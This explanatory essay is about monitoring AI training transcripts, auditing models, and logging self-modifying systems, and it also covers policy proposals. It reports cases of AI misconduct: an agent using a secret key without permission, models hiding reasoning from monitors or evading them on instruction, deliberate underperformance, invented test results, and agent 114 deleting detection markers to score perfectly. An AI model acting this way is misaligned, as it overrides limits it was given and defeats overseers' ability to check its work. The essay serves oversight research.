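Reinforcement learning produces a lot of evidence about a model's behaviour as a by-product, because each transcript shows what training was strengthening at that point. If the bank's mortgage assistant learned to help customers overstate their income, a transcript that nobody has read may explicitly show the first time it did so.

There are usually far too many files for people to read. Suppose the bank trains the assistant on a million practice conversations, each with a 5,000-word transcript. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 333,000 hours to read them all, or 185 years of full-time work. Transcripts of agents are often longer, and much of the text is code that only a specialist can follow. Developers therefore use monitors, which are AI systems that read another system's transcripts and report on them.

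### From transcripts to entries

The bank first has to decide which transcripts the monitor will read. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its evaluations, some of them from partly trained versions of the model, and had a model grade them. Including partly trained versions can reveal a habit that came and went before release. But a sample of 1,000 will probably miss anything rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 10%. The bank would need about 30,000 transcripts to raise that chance to 95%, so to catch serious misconduct, the monitor should read everything if the bank can afford it.

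The monitor then judges each transcript against written questions. A specific question, such as "Did the assistant suggest stating an income that it had reason to think was false?", gets more consistent answers than a vague one, such as "Did the assistant behave badly?" OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes part of the instructions for one such monitor, which had to decide whether Astra behaved well in a security test only because it suspected a trap. The instructions describe the trap and add that merely knowing a test is under way does not count as knowing about the trap. Without that clarification, the monitor might have flagged every transcript that mentioned a test.

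Fixed questions also limit how much a monitor can intrude on people's privacy. Etzioni and Etzioni worry that AI makes even minor offences easy to detect, which could undermine the rule against "fishing expeditions", where police use a search for one thing to look for anything else. Warrants must specify what the police are looking for partly to prevent this. A monitor that reads customers' conversations could also collect facts about their debts and illnesses, so the bank should approve the questions beforehand and store only the answers. The practice conversations involve no real customers, so the bank can safely let the monitor report anything unexpected in them as well.

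Next, software groups similar cases, so that a person can read a few examples of each kind instead of thousands of reports. In Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, a user asks a question in ordinary language about a collection of transcripts, and the tool finds matching passages and sorts them. But grouping can hide a serious case among harmless ones. If five transcripts in a group of 500 are bad and a reviewer reads five at random, the chance of seeing a bad one is only about 5%.

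The monitor writes a summary of each group with links to the exact passages it relied on, which lets a reader check a claim in seconds. It passes doubtful or serious cases to a person. The bank then stores the result, and an entry could read:

> The 8 May checkpoint produced transcript 482,113 on 9 May. Monitor version 1.4, using the instructions of 2 May, answered yes to the second wording of question 3, "Did the assistant suggest stating an income that it had reason to think was false?" It rated the severity 3 and based its answer on the last two sentences of the reply. A compliance officer read the transcript on 12 May and agreed. There are 37 similar cases, the earliest from 6 May.

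The entry includes the monitor's version because a new monitor can make it look as if the model has changed. For example, OpenAI recently increased the number of kinds of misconduct it tracks from 6 to 11, and renamed another measure to describe more precisely what it counts. If the bank keeps the transcripts, it can run the new monitor on the old ones to find out how much of a change in the number of flags comes from the monitor.

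### What developers monitor

OpenAI previously monitored many of its reinforcement-learning runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to all work in which the model uses tools, including evaluations and training runs. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought and actions, and gives each problem a priority. Problems with the highest priority trigger an alert to the security team, and staff can stop the work.

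A similar system has covered Astra's customers since the model's release in September 2026. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI does not apply it to one of its programming interfaces, on which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another, some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can't join them into one transcript. If an agent carried out a fraud over ten such requests, each might look harmless on its own. Because OpenAI has promised not to retain some customers' data, a detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped a conversation isn't always available, and any history that relies on the monitor would lack those explanations.

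OpenAI also used its monitor to compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It took 54,218 past Codex tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models write a new ending. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. To test how realistic this was, a judge saw each new ending beside the original and had to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

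The monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Grade 4 is for conduct that is part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes.

| Monitor's grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
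| 4 | None | None |

In one case the monitor flagged, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it without permission to read Slack messages. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, an exception to the pattern in the totals.

Anthropic's documents show a similar practice over a longer period. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) covers Anthropic's review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, and the card for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) covers the company's review of training data. Anthropic's cards still included such reviews in June 2026, along with monitoring of the models' use inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers automated monitoring during training and evaluations, and tests of the monitors.

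### Automated auditors

A monitor can report only on situations that have already occurred, but an automated auditor can create new ones. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to play the user and simulate the tool results, and another to score the tested model's behavior. An auditor can therefore give every checkpoint the same awkward request and add the results to the history.

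Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, in separate tests of it as an agent without the safeguards it has in normal use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. A development history that recorded only the audit score would omit the refusal result.

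An audit's results also depend heavily on how the auditor words the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to give Astra difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A development history should include both figures, with the exact instructions. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

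Anthropic has built other auditors, which are agents that question a model, examine its internal workings, and propose an explanation for what they find. Some evidence suggests that current models could investigate training runs in a similar way. OpenAI tested Astra on real faults in OpenAI's own research experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve, and Astra scored 78%. The test includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misconduct or a badly designed training task without being told what to look for, but OpenAI gives no separate score for those.

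### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce flags that are nearly all wrong. Suppose that 100 of the bank's million transcripts are bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag 90 bad transcripts and about 5,000 good ones, so only about one flag in 57 will be correct. Good transcripts outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces more false flags than there are bad transcripts.

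One person would need almost a year to read all 5,090 flagged transcripts at 20 minutes each. A second monitor can shorten the list, and it can be slower and more expensive than the first because it reads only the flagged transcripts. OpenAI uses this design in a separate system that looks for dangerous requests about biology and computer security. A fast program picks out conversations on those subjects, and a reasoning model then determines which responses to block.

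Suppose the bank's second monitor keeps 90% of the bad transcripts it receives and 2% of the good ones. It will pass on 81 bad transcripts and 100 good ones, which a person could read in about a week and a half. But it will drop nine more bad transcripts, so the two monitors together will miss 19.

This assumes that the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. If the two are similar models, they may misread the same things. Suppose both always mistake a customer's joke about a fake payslip for real advice, and such jokes account for half of the first monitor's false alarms. The second monitor will then also flag all 2,500 of those and 2% of the other false alarms.

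| Stage | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Share of the list that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After a second monitor with different mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a second monitor that shares half the false alarms | 81 | 2,550 | 3% |

Developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation on a real system, but OpenAI's comparison puts an upper limit on the false alarm rate. The monitor gave Astra a grade of 3 or higher in about 0.063% of tasks, or 630 in a million. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false alarm rate at that level would be about the same, which is much lower than in the example. OpenAI describes four of the 34 cases but doesn't report how many of them a person confirmed. The monitor flagged about 7,400 tasks at grades 1 and 2, so a company that wanted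 to check those would still need to group them or read a sample.

Nobody should treat an unconfirmed flag as evidence of an offence, so each entry should show whether a person has read the transcript. If a compliance officer sees "severity 3" beside an employee's training run, the chance that the flag is right may be 2% or 45%, and the officer can't tell which without knowing how common the misconduct is.

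### Neutrality and cost

The Etzionis expected AI overseers to be neutral and cheap. Their claim about neutrality covered only privacy and intellectual property, and a monitor would indeed gain nothing by selling a trade secret. But a monitor that favours models like itself would still keep an unreliable record of them.

Published evidence on whether AI monitors favour their own model's work is limited but fairly reassuring. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A bias that small would mostly affect borderline transcripts.

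But the test measures only the effect of the label. Two models from one developer may have learned from similar data and similar human judgements, so one could accept the other's excuses even without a label showing their source. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in its main tests of how easily Astra can be monitored, and as the judge of whether the Codex simulations looked real. Because both models come from OpenAI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from two different companies, though Sol may well be the best monitor OpenAI could use.

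Monitors also make plain errors. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts behind surprising results, they found that a monitor had misjudged whether a user gave approval before or after the model ran some code. In other cases, the monitor counted a model as cheating for trying a shortcut that it then undid. OpenAI's monitor gives its most serious grade, a 4, to a broad plan against the developer. Outside of tests designed to trigger that grade, every 4 it has given was a false alarm. Such a claim could end up in a newspaper or a court, so a person has to check it first.

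The claim about cost is better supported. A transcript of 5,000 words is about 6,700 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, using a monitor to read all one million transcripts would cost about $13,000, compared with about $10 million for people paid $30 an hour. The bank would then pay people about $51,000 to check the 5,090 flags from the first monitor, so most of the expense would come from false alarms.

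Monitoring an agent while it works takes more compute than checking its transcript afterward. If an agent takes 100 steps and the monitor rereads the whole transcript after each one, the monitor reads about 50 times as much text as it would by reading the transcript once at the end. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitoring of customers' use of Astra as having a "significant compute cost". But a development history doesn't need live monitoring. A bank that only wants to know what its model learned can run the monitor overnight.

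### How training can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Reducing a model's reward in training whenever a monitor flags its chain of thought can make the record worse, though a developer who finds cheating there will be tempted to do it.

Suppose a model earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 points each time a monitor flags it. The model can try to solve the task honestly, which works 30% of the time, or cheat, which always works. The monitor catches 90% of the cheating that the model writes about in its reasoning, but only 10% of the cheating it doesn't mention.

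| What the model does | Average points from the task | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most points, so here it will strengthen cheating that the model doesn't write about. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the model happens to write a bit less about cheating in some attempts than in others, those attempts will earn more reward and training will reinforce them. The flags will then become rarer, and a careless reader of the history will conclude that the training worked. OpenAI researchers saw this in a 2025 experiment, when a model they penalised for planning to cheat kept cheating but revealed less of its intention.

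The same pressure can arise without a penalty. If the bank trains ten versions of the assistant and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may have chosen the most honest version or just the one that says the least. A development history should therefore record every time someone used the monitor's results to set a reward, remove training data or choose a checkpoint.

The usual precaution is to give the grader, the program or model that sets the reward, only the actions and the answer. The monitor reads the reasoning but has no effect on the reward. If the monitor finds cheating, the developer fixes the task so that cheating no longer works. This takes more effort than adding a penalty, but it gives the model no direct incentive to write misleading reasoning.

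### Astra's less revealing reasoning

Keeping the grader away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet it found that Astra's reasoning gives a monitor substantially less information than Sol's does. To test this, OpenAI asked monitors a question about what the model had done, showing them only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. It then checked their answers against a separate grader's.

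The monitor that saw only the reasoning and the monitor that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing before acting. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. Astra also used milder wording, tending to describe a workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code where Sol described it as bypassing a restriction.

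In one test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the patient. Yet its final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. The monitor with access to only actions and answers also did better on Astra than on Sol, both in this test and on average, so Astra was not harder to monitor in every way.

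The UK's AI Security Institute found two abilities that may explain part of this. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a "time horizon" (the length of problem a model solves half the time) of about 31 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though its control weakened over long stretches. A monitor has less reliable evidence when a model can do more without writing out its reasoning and can control what it does write. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

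OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, to test whether monitors would catch it. Astra sometimes succeeded, especially against monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better. Deliberate failure on a test was the hardest to catch, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent text, so it thinks the risk is mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without much written reasoning. It also stresses that Astra did these things when instructed to.

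This limits what the comparison on Codex tasks can prove, because OpenAI's monitor judged those tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the fall from 73 serious flags for Sol to 34 for Astra could be partly due to misconduct that the monitor missed. If serious misconduct had not fallen at all, the monitor would have to be catching less than half as large a share of Astra's serious cases as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better in tests that score what the model does. For example, it tried to get around a warning or a refused permission in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the flag counts don't measure its size.

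OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It reports that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and it is quite confident that the model's design isn't responsible. Critics have still objected to the design, a "looped" network that passes its activations through the same layers more than once and so can do more work before writing each word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies going further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

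The bank should therefore record how much reasoning each version of its assistant writes before answering, and how often it writes none. If flags fall by half in the same week that the reasoning shrinks by half, the bank can conclude very little from the drop in flags.

### Checking the monitor

The simplest way to measure what a monitor misses is to plant cases and count how many it finds. The bank could write 200 transcripts in which an assistant gives unlawful advice and mix them with the real ones. If the monitor flags 180, its detection rate on cases like these is probably between 85% and 93%. OpenAI uses invented cases to check that its monitor can recognise grade 4 conduct, which it has never seen from Astra.

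Planted cases are a good test of a monitor only if they resemble real ones. People tend to write obvious misconduct, and a monitor that catches all of it may still miss an assistant that politely nudges a customer. The bank can make more realistic cases by changing a few sentences in real transcripts, or by fine-tuning a copy of the model to misbehave and collecting what it writes. It should repeat the test for each new version of the model, because a monitor that worked on the April version's long explanations may fail on the June version's short ones. It also needs to keep a separate file identifying the planted transcripts, or an investigator could mistake them for evidence.

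Human spot checks are better at revealing false alarms than misses. In the earlier example, ten bad transcripts remain among nearly 995,000 that the monitor didn't flag, so someone who reads 1,000 of these has only a 1% chance of finding one. But reading 100 flagged transcripts shows whether most of the flags are wrong and what triggers the false alarms. Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the monitor's, since a confident explanation is easy to agree with. They should also check the labels used to score the monitor. When OpenAI reviewed one of its tests by hand, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader rather than cases where the model had hidden its reasoning.

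A monitor from another developer deals with the problem of shared blind spots. It also comes closest to answering the Etzionis' question about who guards the guardians, because a company can't quietly adjust a monitor that somebody else runs. Having a model review its own developer's work is a weaker check because the model isn't independent of the company. Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, included in the company's August risk report, may still catch mistakes.

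Outsiders need proper access, and at present they often don't get it. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its reasoning mentioned that it might be under test. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The AI Security Institute used the customer interface, which gives summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in its long security tests.

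A stored record could give outsiders more time to check the training. The bank could keep its training transcripts and publish a hash of the whole collection each day, so that it couldn't later replace awkward transcripts. Months later, an auditor could choose a random sample and run a different company's monitor on it.

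## Recording the changes a model makes to itself

For every update discussed so far, someone at the bank or its supplier decided to train the model, and that person could write the entry. But some systems change without such a decision. A model may train itself on what it reads at work, an agent may rewrite its own software, and a developer's AI agents may write much of the training code for the next model. In these cases, software has to write the entries automatically, and the developer has to make sure the AI making the changes can't edit or skip them.

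### Models that write their own training data

A language model normally keeps nothing from a document once the conversation ends. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model store what it reads in its weights. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of statements that follow from the passage. Software then fine-tunes the model on the passage and these statements by training an adapter, and asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

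The team used reinforcement learning to make the self-edits more useful. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software trained separate copies of the model on each self-edit, tested them, and kept the one that led to the best answers for each passage. It then trained the model on those 50 self-edits. Each round took 750 short training runs and about six hours on two graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly after two rounds.

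| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| With the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| With statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| With the model's own statements, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage at a time, the lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. Telling the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing what follows from it, raised the score from 39.7% to 49.4% without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the original instruction added only about 7 points. An entry should therefore include the instruction as well as the text the model wrote.

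In another experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful attempts from 20% to 72.5% (29 of 40). But the attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the team had picked because it knew the model could solve them with the right settings.

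SEAL also forgets some of what it learned in earlier updates. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on those gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. The reward had measured only what the model learned from the new passage.

Later systems try to fix this. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) includes forgetting in the reward and keeps some old material to measure it. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) has the model write questions based on a few old examples and record its answers before an update. It then weakens the parts of the update that would change those answers. Across five models and four benchmarks, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, but did not eliminate it.

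A model can also learn from its users' feedback, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies when this makes a small model better and when it makes it worse. The paper cites earlier findings that optimising an imperfect measure of success eventually reduces actual success, and that a model can deteriorate over several generations of training on its own output. The bank's mortgage assistant could have the first problem if it trained itself on customers' ratings, because customers who want a larger loan may rate it highly for helping them overstate their income.

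### Why an approval lapses

Suppose the bank validates its assistant on 1 June and the assistant then trains itself every night. By 1 September it has gone through 92 updates, and the June test results describe a model that no customer uses. Nagaraj calls the distance between the last validation and the current model the "Continuous Validation Gap". The rules banks follow require monitoring after approval, but that monitoring covers changes in the world around a fixed model, such as a recession that makes more borrowers default. If the assistant's accuracy falls in August, the bank can't tell whether its borrowers or its model changed unless it has a record of the model.

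An approval can stop being valid even if the model learns nothing harmful. Zweiger and colleagues only measured whether models forgot facts, but the models that Kaplan fine-tuned on correct medical advice became less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model that spends three months learning about new mortgage products could lose some of its caution in the same way.

Nagaraj's proposed log entries can show when a model changed, but not why. To find the reason, an investigator also needs the conversation or document that prompted the update, the self-edit, the settings, the rejected self-edits with their scores, and the results on old questions. The software should write the entry before the new weights go into use, so nobody can release an update and forget to log it. Nagaraj also points out that an unusually long gap between entries is suspicious if the model is supposed to be learning.

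Saving the weights need not take much storage. An adapter like the ones in SEAL would take up roughly 160 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the whole model, so a year of nightly updates would fit in about 60 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder problem, because a self-edit can restate a customer's financial details in new words. If the customer later asks the bank to delete the conversation, the details could remain in both the self-edit and the weights.

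### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a system built to improve coding agents. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

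The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from its archive. Another model usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent, first on ten programming tasks and then on more if it does well. Any agent that works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

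The system picks parents at random, but favours agents with high scores and few children. If s is an agent's score between 0 and 1, and c is the number of its children, its weight in the draw is

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27. The system is therefore more likely to build on the weaker agent.

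After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included a tool that replaces a single piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

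The improved code also worked with a model that the system had not used during its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

### A faked result and its ancestors

During this work, Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the record of a task became very long, the language model sometimes wrote results for tests it had never run. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each one confirmed.

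The researchers then ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for another 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. To detect invented results, they had the agent's software add markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, although the model could still invent results. A comment in the new code described the edit as using a structured format instead of text markers, which sounds like routine tidying.

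The archive links every agent to its parent and to the change in its code, so the researchers could identify the exact edit that introduced the cheat. It also contained agent 96, which scored only 1.67 but had reduced the problem without cheating. That better solution would have been lost if the researchers had kept only the highest-scoring agent, which had cheated.

The archive helped explain the cheating, but it did not flag it. Somebody had to doubt the perfect score and read the code. An automatic rule could help by sending a person any change to the logging or testing code. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

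### What the logs reveal to outsiders

Zhang and colleagues published their logs, so an outsider could check how the system had improved. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, examined 145 changes that the system had each made in response to one failed task. If seeing that failure helped, the new agent should fix that task more often than the other tasks its parent had failed. It fixed the chosen task in 12 cases, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance.

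A typical change on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, out of 58. Rong He also simulated a system whose changes did no good on average, but which built on the variants that happened to score well. The best simulated agent typically solved 51% of the tasks, close to the real system's 50%. This doesn't prove that the real changes were random, and in separate experiments with small models, seeing a failure sometimes helped to fix it. The study is also one author's preprint. But the result is a good reason not to treat the explanation attached to a change as evidence of what the change did. An entry should list the tasks a change fixed and those it broke, because a small gain in the overall score can hide both.

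Newer systems need more detailed entries. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can learn from how an agent on another branch attempted the same task, so the entry has to name both agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. Two customers using the same version of such an agent on the same day could be running different code, so the operator would have to save the code after every edit, along with the transcript of the task.

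The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was trustworthy partly because the agents could not modify the program that picked parents, ran tests and kept the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents also let the AI edit the procedure for making changes. If that procedure also writes the log, an agent could tamper with the whole history, as agent 114 did with the markers. This is another reason to prevent agents from modifying the logging program.

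### Models that help to build their successors

An AI can shape the next model without changing itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release. According to the announcement, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Codex also proposed fixes and built programs to show researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Codex was therefore helping to produce the evidence that a development history relies on, so the history should identify which programs Codex wrote.

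Developers have begun to publish measures of how much of this work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

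These figures can't be compared, because one is a share of a company's work and the other describes what a system can do. The companies also produced both figures themselves. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company might want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid regulation. An outsider could check the index by having another developer's model rate a random sample of the same work.

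A company-wide percentage would be little help to someone investigating the bank's assistant. Suppose an AI agent at the bank changed the assistant's reward so that every completed mortgage application counted as a success, and the assistant then began recommending unsuitable loans. The investigator needs to know which model proposed the change, what instructions it had, which tests it ran, and who approved it. If nobody read the change, the entry should show that too. The bank then couldn't claim that its staff had approved the new reward, and a manager couldn't easily blame an engineer who had never seen it.

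### Whether review keeps pace

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run produced 80 changes in two weeks, or about six a day, so one person could have read them all. A large developer's agents may produce far more. If they propose 2,000 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing each day's changes would take 500 hours, or the full working day of more than 60 people. Three or four people could review a random 5%, but they would catch a single harmful change only one time in 20.

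Sorting the changes by what they affect is more efficient. If 3% of them touch the rewards, the training data, the tests or the logs, two people can read all 60. The sorting should depend on which files a change touches, not on how the AI describes it, because agent 114's comment would have made its change look harmless. This will still miss some changes, because an edit to shared code can alter the reward without touching the file that defines it.

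Another AI can read the rest, though AI monitors make mistakes, so the history should distinguish changes that a person read from those that only an AI read. Approval alone is poor evidence that anyone read a change, since someone who approved 40 changes in ten minutes almost certainly didn't read them. The review software can also log when a reviewer opened each change and for how long.

### Proposals to make developers disclose it

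In August 2026, US Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much of their AI-assisted work had no human review and how they estimated this. When the government tests a model before release, it would also have to measure the model's ability to do AI research. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies asked the government to support international work on managing automated AI development.

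The question about unreviewed work is a good one because a developer can answer it accurately only if it records which changes nobody read. But Harrigan's office says the evaluations would remain voluntary, so a developer with an embarrassing answer could decline to take part.

CAISI would also have little power to insist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing models before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it is confidential and that companies don't have to disclose whether they took part.

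Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a related bill by the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. Reportable incidents include evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful systems by itself. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours. The Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network support the bill. The bill would alert the government to a new ability, but a routine change that nobody read would probably not count as an incident.

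Moran and Whitesides have since launched a congressional caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Democrat, according to Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress calls on Congress to set up a joint committee to deal with the dangers of automated AI research.

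OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, they would include shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and common procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until there are safe conditions for it. It doesn't want the standards to become a system of licences or compulsory tests before release, and would let each government decide whether to put them into law. Shared measures would make figures like Anthropic's 26% easier to compare, but a company that helps write the standards can also influence what they measure.

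The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in October, with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work, as a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

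Before these proposals, Hyperdimensional opposed imposing safety standards on automated AI research for the time being. It accepts that the subject is important and that the public mostly has to trust the companies, but doubts that policymakers could design good rules yet. This objection applies more strongly to rules about how developers may use AI than to a duty to record that use, since keeping a record doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which methods are safe.

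### Logging every change or limiting what can change

A developer can let an AI change anything about itself and log every change, or let it make only the kinds of change that somebody has approved beforehand. American medical device regulators already accept plans that specify the permitted changes in advance. Limiting the changes reduces how much people have to review and can stop a harmful change before it affects anyone, whereas a log only helps people find it afterwards.

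SEAL already works within such a limit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model, but both that study and SEAL let the model choose only its training data and settings. The method of updating the weights stays fixed, so an investigator knows to examine the data and settings. But approving the method doesn't make its results safe, because training data alone can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that data.

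*In-Cell Learning* (2026) aims to preserve a model's approval while it learns in use by limiting the size of each change. It argues that the main drawback of such learning is losing certification, because test reports and outside approvals all refer to one particular released file. Developers often shrink that file by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. The method lets a weight change only if it still rounds to the same value, so the released file never changes.

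This could mislead a regulator. If the model has learned anything, the weights it is running on must differ from the rounded ones in the file. But the file's hash would still match after every update, even if the model now treated customers differently. The regulator should therefore ask for a hash of the weights in use and also test the running model.

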